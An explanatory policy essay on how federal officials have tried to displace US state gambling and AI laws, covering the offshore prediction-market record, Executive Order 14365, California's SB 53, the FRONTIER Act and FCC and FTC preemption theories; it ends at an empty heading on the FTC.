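The Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006 forbids gambling businesses to accept most payments for illegal online bets, and regulations under it require banks and card networks to have procedures for blocking those payments. PartyGaming, an online poker company listed on the London stock market, stopped serving Americans as soon as the bill became law. Companies without public shareholders were less deterred, and PokerStars and Full Tilt Poker stayed and took over much of the business PartyGaming had left.

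The act's payment controls have since weakened. A bank can refuse a card payment to a casino, but it has no part in a transfer between cryptocurrency wallets. The act also exempts trades on a designated contract market (DCM), so the controls don't apply to trades on a federally licensed exchange. That exemption may be worth nearly as much to an exchange as the freedom from gambling tax, because customers can fund their accounts from an ordinary bank.

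Geographic blocking works when the company wants it to. A licensed sportsbook must know where each customer is, so it checks the phone's location as well as its internet address, and it can lose its license if it is careless. Polymarket's foreign exchange did not risk losing a license, and it gained a paying customer when an American got around the block. Traders Union's *U.S. offshore prediction market activity reaches up to $34 billion, report says*, which covers the same research by Crane's firm, adds that many offshore platforms do not check who their customers are. A loosely enforced block mainly gives the company something to show a regulator.

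Prosecution has had the sharpest effects, hitting companies whose people or money American authorities could reach. In 2006 federal agents arrested David Carruthers, the chief executive of the British-listed bookmaker BetonSports, while he was changing planes in Texas. The company closed its American business and Carruthers went to prison. In April 2011 prosecutors in New York charged the founders of PokerStars and Full Tilt Poker, among others, accusing them of disguising players' deposits as payments to invented online shops. Both sites stopped taking Americans' money for poker within days. The payment law alone had not driven them out, but it had pushed them into bank fraud, which made the criminal case much easier to bring.

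Prosecutors can also charge the customer. In 2026 they indicted an Army sergeant over bets he placed on Polymarket's foreign exchange about the capture of the Venezuelan president. *Prediction Market Monday*, a comparison by the Digital Chamber, a cryptocurrency trade group, lists no American oversight for offshore markets. That is roughly true for the platforms, but the sergeant was still subject to American law. Such cases punish people who trade on secrets, however, and would not discourage an ordinary customer with a VPN who wants to bet on a game.

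Giving offshore markets a legal way to operate in the United States has done more than the other tools to change where Americans trade. Traders Union reports an estimate that offshore platforms handled 84.4% of prediction market trading in 2024 and 60.9% in 2025, when Kalshi had begun selling sports contracts. Total trading grew from $16.8 billion to $65 billion, however, so offshore trading still nearly tripled, from about $14 billion to almost $40 billion. Polymarket's foreign volume did not fall until the second half of 2026, when its own American exchange was open to everyone.

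PokerStars had returned to the US market the same way a decade earlier. It settled with the Justice Department for $731 million in 2012, a Canadian company bought it in 2014, and New Jersey licensed it in 2015. Both companies came back through a purchase, with brands Americans knew from years of illegal service. The drawback of letting such companies return is that it rewards operators that broke the rules over those that stayed out of the market, unless the penalty is large. Polymarket's penalty was $1.4 million, far less than the PokerStars settlement.

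In August 2025, CFTC staff tried to widen the route by reminding foreign exchanges that they can register with the agency and give people in the United States direct access to their trading, according to Morrison Foerster's *CFTC Staff Issue Advisory for Non-U.S. Trading Platforms to Onshore Trading Activity*. Registration would be of limited use to a prediction market. If event contracts are swaps, as the CFTC maintains, ordinary customers may trade them only on a DCM, and registering as a foreign exchange does not make a company a DCM. A company in Polymarket's position would still have to build or buy an American exchange.

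## The federal effort to override state AI laws

There is no general federal AI statute, so federal officials who want to displace state AI laws have used lawsuits, grant conditions and agency statements since December 2025, while asking Congress to pass one. By early December 2026, these efforts had produced neither a court ruling against a state AI law nor a federal statute.

### The state laws

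California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a scale that few developers reach. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. All covered developers must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

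New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The two laws overlap heavily, but New York gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. In May 2026 Illinois legislators passed a similar bill, SB 315, which also requires an independent auditor to check whether developers follow their own policies, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

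Colorado's 2024 act would have required companies to assess AI systems used in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters for bias, and to take reasonable care that those systems did not discriminate. Before it took effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, 2026, that relies mainly on notifying the people affected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, complained that the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

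Other laws deal with companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. New York's has applied since November 2025 and California's SB 243 since January 2026. Both require companies to make clear that the companion is software and to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide. California also lets injured users sue and adds protections for minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break. More states, both Republican-led and Democratic-led, adopted limits on chatbots in 2026.

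### The December 2025 order

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). An executive order directs federal agencies and does not itself override state law. State AI laws therefore remain enforceable until a court or Congress acts, as the law firm ZwillGen noted in *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025).

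The order gave most agencies 90 days, and most of them missed the deadline:

| Instrument | Due | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force | January 10, 2026 | Created by a memo of January 9; a suit over Colorado's act, with no ruling |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | March 11 | Not public by April 24; no sign of it since |
| Conditions on broadband money | March 11 | Overdue on April 24; partial guidance on the money in September |
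| FTC policy statement | March 11 | Proposed on July 1 |
| FCC proceeding on a disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | No sign of one |
| Recommendation to Congress | No date | Published on March 20 |

The April status comes from Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's November 29 review of the year's federal actions mentioned neither a Commerce list nor an FCC proceeding.

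The task force's only job is to challenge state AI laws. S&P Global reports that the Justice Department pointed to the January memo when asked about the task force's progress. The task force has no special powers, but like the CFTC it can sue a state in the name of the United States. LawAI, a legal research group, expects it to argue that state laws violate the dormant commerce clause or that existing federal regulations preempt them, though the order also lets it use any other legal ground.

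The dormant commerce clause is a rule courts have inferred from Congress's power over interstate commerce. It stops states from favoring their own businesses or placing clearly excessive burdens on trade between states, even where Congress has passed no law. A challenge to SB 53 under this rule looks weak, because the law treats a developer in Texas the same as one in San Francisco. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on pork from closely confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The Court declined to strike down a law merely because it changes how companies elsewhere do business.

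Preemption by existing regulations has a more basic problem, because there are few federal regulations on AI models for a state law to contradict. The order's instructions to the FCC and the FTC look like an attempt to create some.

Other parts of the order depend on the Commerce Department's list of state AI laws. The list would determine which laws are referred to the task force and which states lose broadband money, and it would start the FCC's 90-day clock. Its delay has therefore held up much of the rest of the order. Being listed would not invalidate a state law.

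The order required the list to include laws that make models "alter their truthful outputs" or that force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. SB 53's public reports could fall into the second category. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) was unsure whether the list would also include the chatbot laws. The order exempts child safety only from the recommendation to Congress, so nothing in the text stops the task force from suing over SB 243, although ZwillGen describes child safety as carved out of the preemption effort. The White House has said that it will not target laws that protect children and consumers, but that is a promise about enforcement and could change.

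The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which Congress created in 2021, gives states about $42 billion to extend internet service. Roughly half was left after the states planned their networks. The order makes states with laws on the Commerce list ineligible for the leftover money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law." It also tells agencies to consider attaching similar conditions to other discretionary grants. Under those conditions, a state that already has such a law could keep a grant by promising not to enforce the law while the grant lasts.

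A condition of this kind offers the state a bargain rather than displacing its law, and the Supreme Court has limited what the federal government may demand in return. Conditions have to be clear when the state accepts the money, related to the purpose of the program, and not so costly to refuse that the state has no real choice. The executive branch also needs authority from Congress to impose them. The 2021 law does not mention AI, so a state could argue that it never agreed to give up AI laws in exchange for broadband funding. In an attempt to connect the two subjects, the order requires the Commerce Department to explain how differing state AI rules threaten broadband projects and the applications that use them.

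The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the Commerce Department that runs the program, was slow to decide what to do with the leftover money. NTIA head Arielle Roth told a House subcommittee on June 30 that guidance on about $20 billion would come "this summer" (Roll Call, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*, 2026). In September the agency directed some of the money to homes and businesses that still lacked service but had missed out on the previous year's bidding. *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (Neenan, 2026) reported that further guidance was not imminent. Until Commerce publishes its list of states, the order's condition cannot apply to any of them.

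A dispute in California shows how such a condition could work. The state had until November 1, 2026, to accept a $1.42 billion broadband grant on terms that would stop it from enforcing its own internet regulations for 14 years (Dayen, *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*, 2026). Advocacy groups urged the state to refuse. A letter from California's utilities commission did not change the federal position (Neenan, *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*, 2026). These terms concern internet service, not AI, but they could suspend a state's rules for longer than any AI bill now before Congress is likely to last unchanged, without a court having to find those rules preempted.

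The order asked the FCC, which regulates communications, to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt state ones. It asked the FTC, which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, to explain when that ban preempts state laws. Whether either agency has the power to preempt state laws is disputed.

The FTC's commissioners voted 2–0 on July 1, 2026, to seek comments on a proposed statement that treats a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme." Suppose a lender's model predicts that applicants from one group will default more often. A state law against discriminatory results might lead the lender to adjust the scores. Under the statement's reasoning, if the original scores were accurate, the adjusted ones are false, and selling them as accurate deceives the buyer, so the company cannot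 obey both the state law and the federal ban on deception.

The conflict is less severe than that. A company that tells its customers how it adjusted the scores has not deceived them, and it could often reduce bias without changing any output by choosing different data or using the model for fewer decisions. The statement also came late, since Colorado had replaced its act seven weeks before the vote. EPIC told the FTC on July 31 that the agency lacked authority to preempt state law, and the statement was still a proposal at the end of November. Even a final version would only announce how the FTC reads the law, and courts could disagree.

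### The suits over Colorado's act

The December order described and criticized only one state law, Colorado's 2024 act. It asserted that the act's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" may force models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department both went to court over the act, but Colorado replaced it before any judge ruled. The Associated Press wrote in mid-June that the White House had given no indication of having gone to court over a state AI law. This is hard to reconcile with Broadband Breakfast's account of the Justice Department's suit, unless the AP was discounting the case because Colorado had replaced the act a month earlier.

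The administration could count the new law as a success because it repealed the act the administration disliked, but it's less clear how much the suits contributed. Colorado had already postponed the act in 2025, before the December order, and business groups had pressed for changes from the start. AP also reports that governors elsewhere had vetoed or derailed broad AI bills because they thought them too hard on the industry. Judges don't usually decide whether a repealed law was valid, so the suits left no precedent, and the arguments against state AI laws are no more tested than when Trump signed the order.

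### Attempts in Congress

Congress could settle most of these disputes with an express preemption clause, and members have tried several times to pass one. In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into that year's budget bill. The digital rights group EFF objected that the ban would override existing protections and could freeze AI regulation for a decade. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas supported a version tied to broadband funding, partly because the budget procedure allows only provisions that affect federal spending or revenue. Senators voted 99–1 on July 1, 2025, to strike it, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute. The ban would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones, which helps explain why almost no senator voted to keep it.

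House leaders next considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill. On December 2, 2025, Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded that the bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Trump signed his order nine days later.

The White House sent Congress a four-page framework on March 20, 2026, calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard." Technology companies and investors praised it. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) reports that legislators from states with AI laws objected. Axios described the framework as closer to a list of priorities than a plan.

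Of the several proposals in Congress, the leading one came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. On June 4, 2026, they released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, with two more members from each party. After a hostile reception they took out the parts on frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones, and introduced them on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925:

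| | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (July bill) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of preemption | Three years | No end date |
| State laws displaced | Those "specifically regulating the development" of a model | New obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |
| State laws kept | Rules on use and deployment | Rules on use and deployment, general laws, protection of minors, state procurement |
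| Who must publish a safety plan | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over 36 months |
| Maximum penalty for breaking the safety rules | $1 million a day | $1 million a day per violation |

Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft would have replaced state rules with federal ones. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It would also have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that evaluates AI models, a statutory basis and $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

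Published accounts disagree on which state laws the draft covered. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override laws such as Illinois's SB 315. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), thought its language could preempt the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" those three laws, and listed as preempted one California law on training data and part of another on watermarks. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the bill does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. DLA Piper's reading is the safer one, since laws on how companies test and report on their models do regulate development.

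Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) describes state officials' fear of losing their power to legislate. Brad Carson, head of the AI safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake," and his group ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. AP reported "withering criticism" from senior members of both parties.

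The July bill's preemption is narrower. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the bill's targets, but the text leaves some doubt about whether it displaces them. Section 9 of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), as Trahan's office published it, forbids states to "adopt or enforce" requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. "New" could mean obligations created after the act passes, or any obligation beyond the federal ones. The sponsors plainly intend the second meaning, because they target SB 53, which is already in force. SB 53's protections for employees who report dangers might survive on either reading, since the covered subjects do not include them.

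The chatbot laws seem mostly safe from preemption, because the bill preserves state rules on deployment and on the protection of minors. But the subjects it preempts include reports to a state about "safety or security incidents involving an AI model," a phrase that is not limited to catastrophes. California requires chatbot operators to report how often they refer users to crisis services. A company that both trains the model and runs the chatbot counts as a developer, so it could argue that the federal act displaces this duty, though a court would probably apply the exception for deployment rules.

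H.R. 9925 went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee the day its sponsors introduced it, and the committee had not acted on it as of September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. The midterm elections have since changed who will write the next version. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to keep multiplying but thinks Democratic control of both chambers could bring a federal standard.

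On November 19 Trahan called for "floor preemption," under which the federal act would override only state laws that are less protective. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide which law is more protective. New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports is clearly stricter than a federal deadline of 15 days would be. It is harder to say whether a state law that makes developers publish more about their security is more protective than a federal law that lets them keep those details from attackers.

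A floor would also leave SB 53 and the RAISE Act largely in place, the opposite of what Trump asked for in December 2025. He can still veto a bill in 2027, and Democrats will need Republican votes to reach the two-thirds majorities required to override him.

### Early government access to new models

At the start of June 2026 Trump signed another order, on the federal government's own control over AI. It calls for a voluntary framework under which companies give federal agencies access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

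An October 2026 Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the government's voluntary review framework has become a licensing system in practice. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not allow them back until July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The framework still doesn't make review compulsory, but these actions have made refusing it risky, because the government could take the model off the market anyway.

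Unlike a real license, the framework has had no published conditions and no publicly known deadline for decisions or right to appeal. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about how the framework operates.

The framework does not override any state law, so a company that shows its model to federal officials still has to publish the reports that California requires. Those reports make information about the risks public, whereas under the federal framework it goes only to a few agencies.

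Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would write part of this power into law. The commerce secretary could suspend a frontier model after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most and a final one after 90 unless renewed, and the company could get a hearing and go to court. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on that ground in any other way. Officials could still use export controls for a different stated reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival.

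### The case for a single federal standard

In his December order, Trump objects that state AI laws create 50 different regimes that are hard for start-ups to follow, that some push companies toward ideological bias, and that some regulate conduct in other states. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) likewise presents the FRONTIER Act as a national, risk-based framework.

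The complaint that state laws form a patchwork is weakest for the frontier laws, the main target of the FRONTIER Act. California, New York and Illinois require similar things of the same few companies. SB 53's heaviest duties start at $500 million in annual revenue, so they do not apply to start-ups. A developer can use most of one safety plan in all three states, and handling the remaining differences, such as reporting deadlines, costs little compared with training a model.

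The complaint is stronger for laws on how businesses use AI. Dozens of states are considering rules on hiring, lending and chatbots, and a small company selling the same software everywhere would have to follow all of them. But the Obernolte-Trahan bills leave those laws in place. They would make the rules uniform where states already agree most, while keeping the differences that are most expensive for small firms.

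A better argument for federal control is that judging whether a model can help with a biological or cyber weapon may require classified knowledge of how such weapons work. A state attorney general's office does not have that knowledge. An attack with such a weapon would also cross state borders, so if California misjudges the danger, Kansans are exposed without having had a vote on the law. These arguments support federal testing and emergency powers, but they are a much weaker reason to stop states from asking companies to publish their safety plans.

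### The case for state laws

Defenders of state laws first point out that Congress has passed no general AI law, while states have acted repeatedly, often with support from both parties. Illinois legislators passed SB 315 almost unanimously. AP quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data privacy nonprofit, as saying that legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, despite Trump's order, and that Republicans were among the sponsors.

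States have also corrected themselves quickly. California's governor vetoed a broad AI safety bill in 2024, and legislators returned a year later with the narrower SB 53. Colorado replaced its AI act before the original took effect. Illinois added audits to the requirements California and New York had chosen, and the FRONTIER Act now includes an annual audit requirement too. A single federal law in 2024 might have entrenched an early mistake nationwide, though defenders of preemption can reply that companies spent two years preparing for a Colorado law that never applied.

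The most common objection is that preemption turns "a state floor" into "a federal ceiling," in the words of Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group. A federal law passed this year would reflect what legislators know about AI now. If a new danger appeared, states could not respond until Congress amended the law, and Congress is slow. The June draft partly answered this objection by limiting preemption to three years, so Congress would have had to renew it or let it end, but the July bill has no time limit.

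A federal ceiling on state rules does less damage when the federal rules are strong. Some of the FRONTIER Act's rules are stricter than SB 53's. The largest developers would need continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier, and officials could stop a dangerous model. Someone who cares mainly about catastrophic risk could reasonably accept preemption on those terms. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the June draft's attention to that risk but opposed its preemption clause, arguing that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts."

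## Which parts of the event-contract record apply to AI

Federal officials have little to use against state AI laws without a preemption clause, which is why the fight over one matters so much. Kalshi has a federal statute, a federal license and a federal agency's support, and it has still lost in three of four appeals courts. An opponent of a state AI law has almost none of these advantages. There is no ruling on a state AI law, so how courts would probably treat each gap has to be inferred from the Kalshi opinions and two decades of broadband lawsuits.

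### What Kalshi has and an AI developer lacks

| Element | Event contracts | AI in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute covering the product | The CEA, if a sports contract is a swap | No general statute; the FTC Act covers deception by most companies |
| Exclusive jurisdiction | The CFTC has it over swaps on a DCM | No agency has it |
| Federal license | Designation as a DCM | None; a voluntary review before release |
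| Power to define terms | The CFTC and SEC may "further define" a swap | No agency has it for AI |
| Savings clause | Two in the CEA, with disputed meanings | None |
| Traditional state power | Gambling | Hiring, lending, insurance, consumer protection and other areas where people use AI |

The most serious gap is the lack of a federal statute setting a national AI standard. Even Porter, whose opinion is the exchanges' best, started from the rule that preemption arguments "must be grounded in the text and structure" of a federal statute. Judge Roth, dissenting, quoted a Supreme Court opinion that warned against using the Supremacy Clause "to elevate abstract and unenacted legislative desires above state law." A president's wish for one national AI standard is such a desire until Congress enacts it. In the December 2025 order, the administration nearly concedes this. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends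 To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) quotes the line saying that the administration "must act with the Congress" to get its standard. A judge would probably reject a claim that federal law occupies the field of AI, and would not need to define the field to do so.

A broad statute would not preempt state AI laws either, unless it also contained something like the CEA's grant of exclusive jurisdiction. The Communications Act gives the FCC jurisdiction over all interstate communication, but in a 2024 case about internet prices, the Second Circuit found nothing in the act that made this jurisdiction exclusive. The court also said that giving an agency authority over a subject does not by itself bar states from regulating it. So if Congress merely gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a legal mandate to test models, state laws on models would survive.

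Kalshi's license helps it in two ways. It identifies which trades fall within the CFTC's field, and it lets Kalshi argue that a state ban attacks something the federal government has permitted. A developer that gave officials early access to a model could try the second argument, claiming that the government examined the model and did not stop its release. The argument is weak because no statute makes the review a condition of release or gives a company any right for passing it. If the government reviewed a model and took no action, that would be much like the Coast Guard's decision not to require propeller guards, which did not protect the engine maker from a suit under state law. The FRONTIER Act would not strengthen the argument, since it would license the outside verifiers who assess developers, not the models.

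The CFTC has the power to define a swap, so it may be able to settle the dispute by rule. No agency has a similar power to decide what counts as an AI model, a developer or a deployment. If an agency tried, a judge would read the underlying statute independently, as *Loper Bright* requires.

The lack of a savings clause does not hurt the states for now, because there is no federal preemption for such a clause to limit. It will matter as soon as Congress passes an AI law. Under Roth's reasoning about savings clauses, the FRONTIER Act's exceptions for state law would weigh against a claim that the Act occupies the whole field of AI rather than only the subjects it lists.

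States have a mixed claim to traditional authority over AI. They have suppressed gambling since the nineteenth century, but no government has a long tradition of regulating AI. Most state AI laws, however, apply to activities that states have regulated for generations, such as hiring and insurance. Judges would disagree over how to describe what is being regulated, as Porter and Roth did. A state defending SB 53 would call it a public safety law, and a developer would answer that biological weapons are a federal concern. The presumption against preemption mainly settles close cases, so the states are unlikely to need it until there is a federal text whose preemptive effect is a close question.

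States have an especially strong claim to regulate their own use of AI. In *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004), the Supreme Court held that a federal telecommunications law did not override a state's ban on its cities selling phone service. The Court required Congress to be "unmistakably clear" if it meant to limit a state's control over its own subdivisions. The Sixth Circuit applied the same rule in 2016 against the FCC, which had tried to free city broadband networks in Tennessee and North Carolina from state limits. A state law on how police departments or public hospitals may use AI would get similar protection.

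### Broadband and the labels that govern it

Broadband is a closer precedent for AI than event contracts are. In the broadband cases, the FCC wanted to stop states from regulating a service that it had decided not to regulate itself, and federal officials want nearly the same for AI. The CFTC also wants to keep the states out of sports contracts, but it wants to regulate them itself, if lightly.

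The dispute began with two definitions in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. A "telecommunications service" offers to carry information unaltered for the public for a fee, as a phone company carries a call to the number the customer dials. An "information service" offers a way to store, retrieve, transform or otherwise handle information by means of telecommunications, as voicemail does. Telecommunications providers are common carriers, so the FCC can require them to serve the public on reasonable terms, but information services are exempt from that duty.

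Internet access fits both descriptions. A provider carries data, but it also runs a directory that turns website names into numerical addresses and stores copies of popular pages close to its customers. Whether it is mainly a carrier depends on how much weight one gives these extras. A court opinion reprinted in Benjamin and Speta's casebook supplement, *Internet and Telecommunication Regulation* (2020), recounts how the FCC has reclassified broadband over time. The agency called broadband over phone lines a telecommunications service in 1998 and broadband over cable an information service in 2002. The Supreme Court accepted the second label in 2005, and the FCC soon extended it to other kinds of broadband. In 2015 the FCC reclassified all broadband as a telecommunications service so that it could enforce net neutrality, the rule that a provider may not block or slow lawful websites or charge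 them for faster delivery. It returned to the information service label in 2018.

### How the FCC lost the power to preempt

The FCC's 2018 order repealed most of the net neutrality rules and barred states from adopting any rule that the agency had repealed or declined to impose, or any stricter one. In *Mozilla Corp. v. FCC* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the repeal and struck down the ban on state rules.

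The judges reasoned that Congress had given the FCC power over telecommunications, wireless and cable services, and almost none over information services. When the agency classified broadband as an information service, it lost the authority to write its own net neutrality rules, and so it could not forbid states to write theirs. The judges doubted that Congress had let the agency cancel state laws "just by washing its hands of its own regulatory authority."

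The FCC also relied on an older doctrine, the impossibility exception, which lets the agency override a state rule when a service's in-state and interstate parts are inseparable and the rule interferes with federal policy. Internet traffic clearly meets the first condition, since one search may draw on servers in several states. The court answered that the exception helps divide authority between the FCC and the states but "presupposes the existence of statutory authority to regulate." AI developers often argue similarly that a company trains one model for the whole country, so a rule in California affects users in Ohio. After *Mozilla*, that argument is a reason for Congress to act, but it doesn't by itself give an agency any new power.

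The FCC also cited Congress's 1996 declaration that it was national policy to keep the internet's free market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation." An AI company might want to quote the same words, but the court held that a policy of not regulating could not substitute for a grant of power.

Judge Stephen Williams dissented on this part. He thought it paradoxical that the FCC could shield heavy rules from state interference but not light ones. He also argued that the agency had kept its stronger powers and only declined to use them, and that it could return broadband to the telecommunications category whenever it liked.

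After *Mozilla*, the FCC could still challenge a particular state law that actually undermined the 2018 order. For this reason, *Administrative Law Recent Case*, a comment in the Harvard Law Review, warned supporters of net neutrality not to celebrate too early. Internet providers tested the issue by suing to block SB 822, which had written the repealed federal rules into California law. They lost in the Ninth Circuit in *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022). The judges held that the FCC could not preempt a state's rules for a service the agency no longer had authority to regulate. They also rejected field preemption, reasoning that if Congress had meant to displace every state law touching interstate communications, it would not have needed the several narrower preemption clauses in the act.

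The decision binds federal courts throughout the Ninth Circuit, including those in Washington and Oregon, which have their own net neutrality laws, as the Congressional Research Service's *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022) notes. A federal challenge to SB 53 would start in the same circuit. The Second Circuit followed *Mozilla* in 2024 and upheld a New York law that required internet providers to sell low-income households a basic connection for $15 a month.

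Spiwak's law journal article *Can the Federal Communications Commission Preempt State AI Laws* also covers two Eighth Circuit decisions that went the other way. In 2007 the court upheld the FCC's preemption of Minnesota's rules for phone calls made over the internet. In 2018 it held that any state regulation of an information service conflicts with the federal policy of leaving such services alone. The Supreme Court declined to review the second case, but Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, questioned whether a federal policy of nonregulation is "Law" under the Supremacy Clause. If it were, an agency could override states by doing nothing. The Eighth Circuit's rule therefore still applies in a few states, but its validity is doubtful. It is nonetheless the best precedent an AI company has for arguing that federal restraint displaces state law.

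The FCC moved broadband back to the telecommunications category in 2024, and the Sixth Circuit struck that order down in January 2025. *Loper Bright* had ended the deference that let the agency switch between the two categories, so the judges interpreted the definitions themselves and concluded that broadband is an information service. The FCC can no longer reclassify broadband, which probably also weakens Williams's argument that the agency kept its power because it could always do so.

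An agency that decides a service is outside its jurisdiction may therefore lose the power to protect that service from the states. The CFTC has avoided this mistake with sports contracts by insisting that they are swaps. Its October 2026 rule took the opposite position on licensed sportsbooks' bets, deciding that they are not swaps. This meant giving up any claim to shield those bets from New York's 51% tax, but the agency did not want to shield them.

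### O'Rielly's reading of the same history

Michael O'Rielly, who voted for the 2018 order as a Republican FCC commissioner, draws nearly the opposite lesson. He argues in Cablefax, a cable industry publication, that the fight over Kalshi and Polymarket repeats earlier struggles between states and technology companies. He says state-by-state rules fractured markets and raised the cost of serving people across state lines, and he cites privacy law as a warning. Because prediction markets have customers everywhere, he thinks the Commerce Clause lets the federal government take over. He adds that the CFTC has argued "quite convincingly" that Congress already did so.

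O'Rielly is right about the extent of federal power. Congress could have written national rules for broadband and could write them for AI. But his column cites no telecommunications cases, and those cases depended on whether Congress had used its power. In *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI*, a post for Public Knowledge, which campaigns for an open internet, Harold Feld writes that the Constitution lets Congress override state laws on commerce, but "Congress actually has to pass a law to do this." For event contracts, O'Rielly can reply that the CEA is that law. For AI he would have no such law to cite, so his argument is a good reason for Congress to consider passing one but would be weak in court.

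### The FCC and state AI laws

The White House first raised the idea of using the FCC against state AI laws in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. FCC chairman Brendan Carr then pointed to section 253 of the Communications Act, which lets the agency preempt state laws that prohibit anyone from providing a telecommunications service. He said the section covers state laws that block "modern infrastructure." Feld replied that those words are not in the statute.

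The FCC then sought public comment on the idea in two proceedings on phone and wireless networks. According to Regulatory Oversight, a law firm's blog, it asked whether state limits on AI might effectively prohibit wireless service, and invited commenters to "provide legal theories" for preempting them. These requests suggest that the agency was unsure of its authority.

It is hard to see how SB 53 could prohibit a telecommunications service, since a phone company can connect a call without publishing a safety plan or reporting an AI incident. A narrower preemption claim could work. Section 253 might well apply if a state barred carriers from using AI to route calls or detect network failures and the ban made it impractical to run a phone network. That claim would cover only a few hypothetical laws, and none that the White House has complained about.

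A current proposal illustrates the FCC's ordinary use of its powers. Neenan (2026), in *FCC Circulating Order to Preempt California Copper Retirement Rules*, reported on October 30 that the agency was considering an order, requested by AT&T, to preempt California's rules on retiring copper lines. Telephone service over copper wires is a telecommunications service and clearly within the FCC's jurisdiction, unlike an AI model, which does not connect calls.

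State attorneys general have told the FCC that AI is an information service and so falls outside section 253, an argument the California Attorney General has published. Feld doubts that AI is even an information service, because the definition requires delivery "via telecommunications," and since the Sixth Circuit's ruling, the broadband that carries AI to its users is not telecommunications. Feld's position is safer for the states. In the Eighth Circuit, which includes Minnesota and Missouri, a company could accept the attorneys general's label and argue that federal policy protects every information service from state regulation.

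Spiwak's rejection of the FCC's theory may be the strongest evidence against it. He wants Congress to override state AI laws and fears what he calls "Death by Fifty State Cuts," yet he describes relying on the Communications Act as "a Quixotic exercise in futility." He also worries that if the FCC did preempt state laws by claiming authority over AI, a later commission could use the same claim to regulate AI companies. Kalshi accepted a similar bargain when it took on a federal exchange's duties in return for federal protection, but AI companies have mostly asked for protection with as few duties as possible.

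The December 2025 order asked the FCC to consider a disclosure standard for AI. The closest precedent is the transparency rules for internet providers in the FCC's 2018 order, which the court upheld in *Mozilla*. The FCC based those rules on section 257 of the act, which concerns barriers to entering the market for telecommunications and information services. If AI counts as an information service, the agency could try to use the same section for AI developers. But a federal disclosure rule would not automatically preempt a state one, since a company can usually file both reports.

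### The FTC and state AI laws

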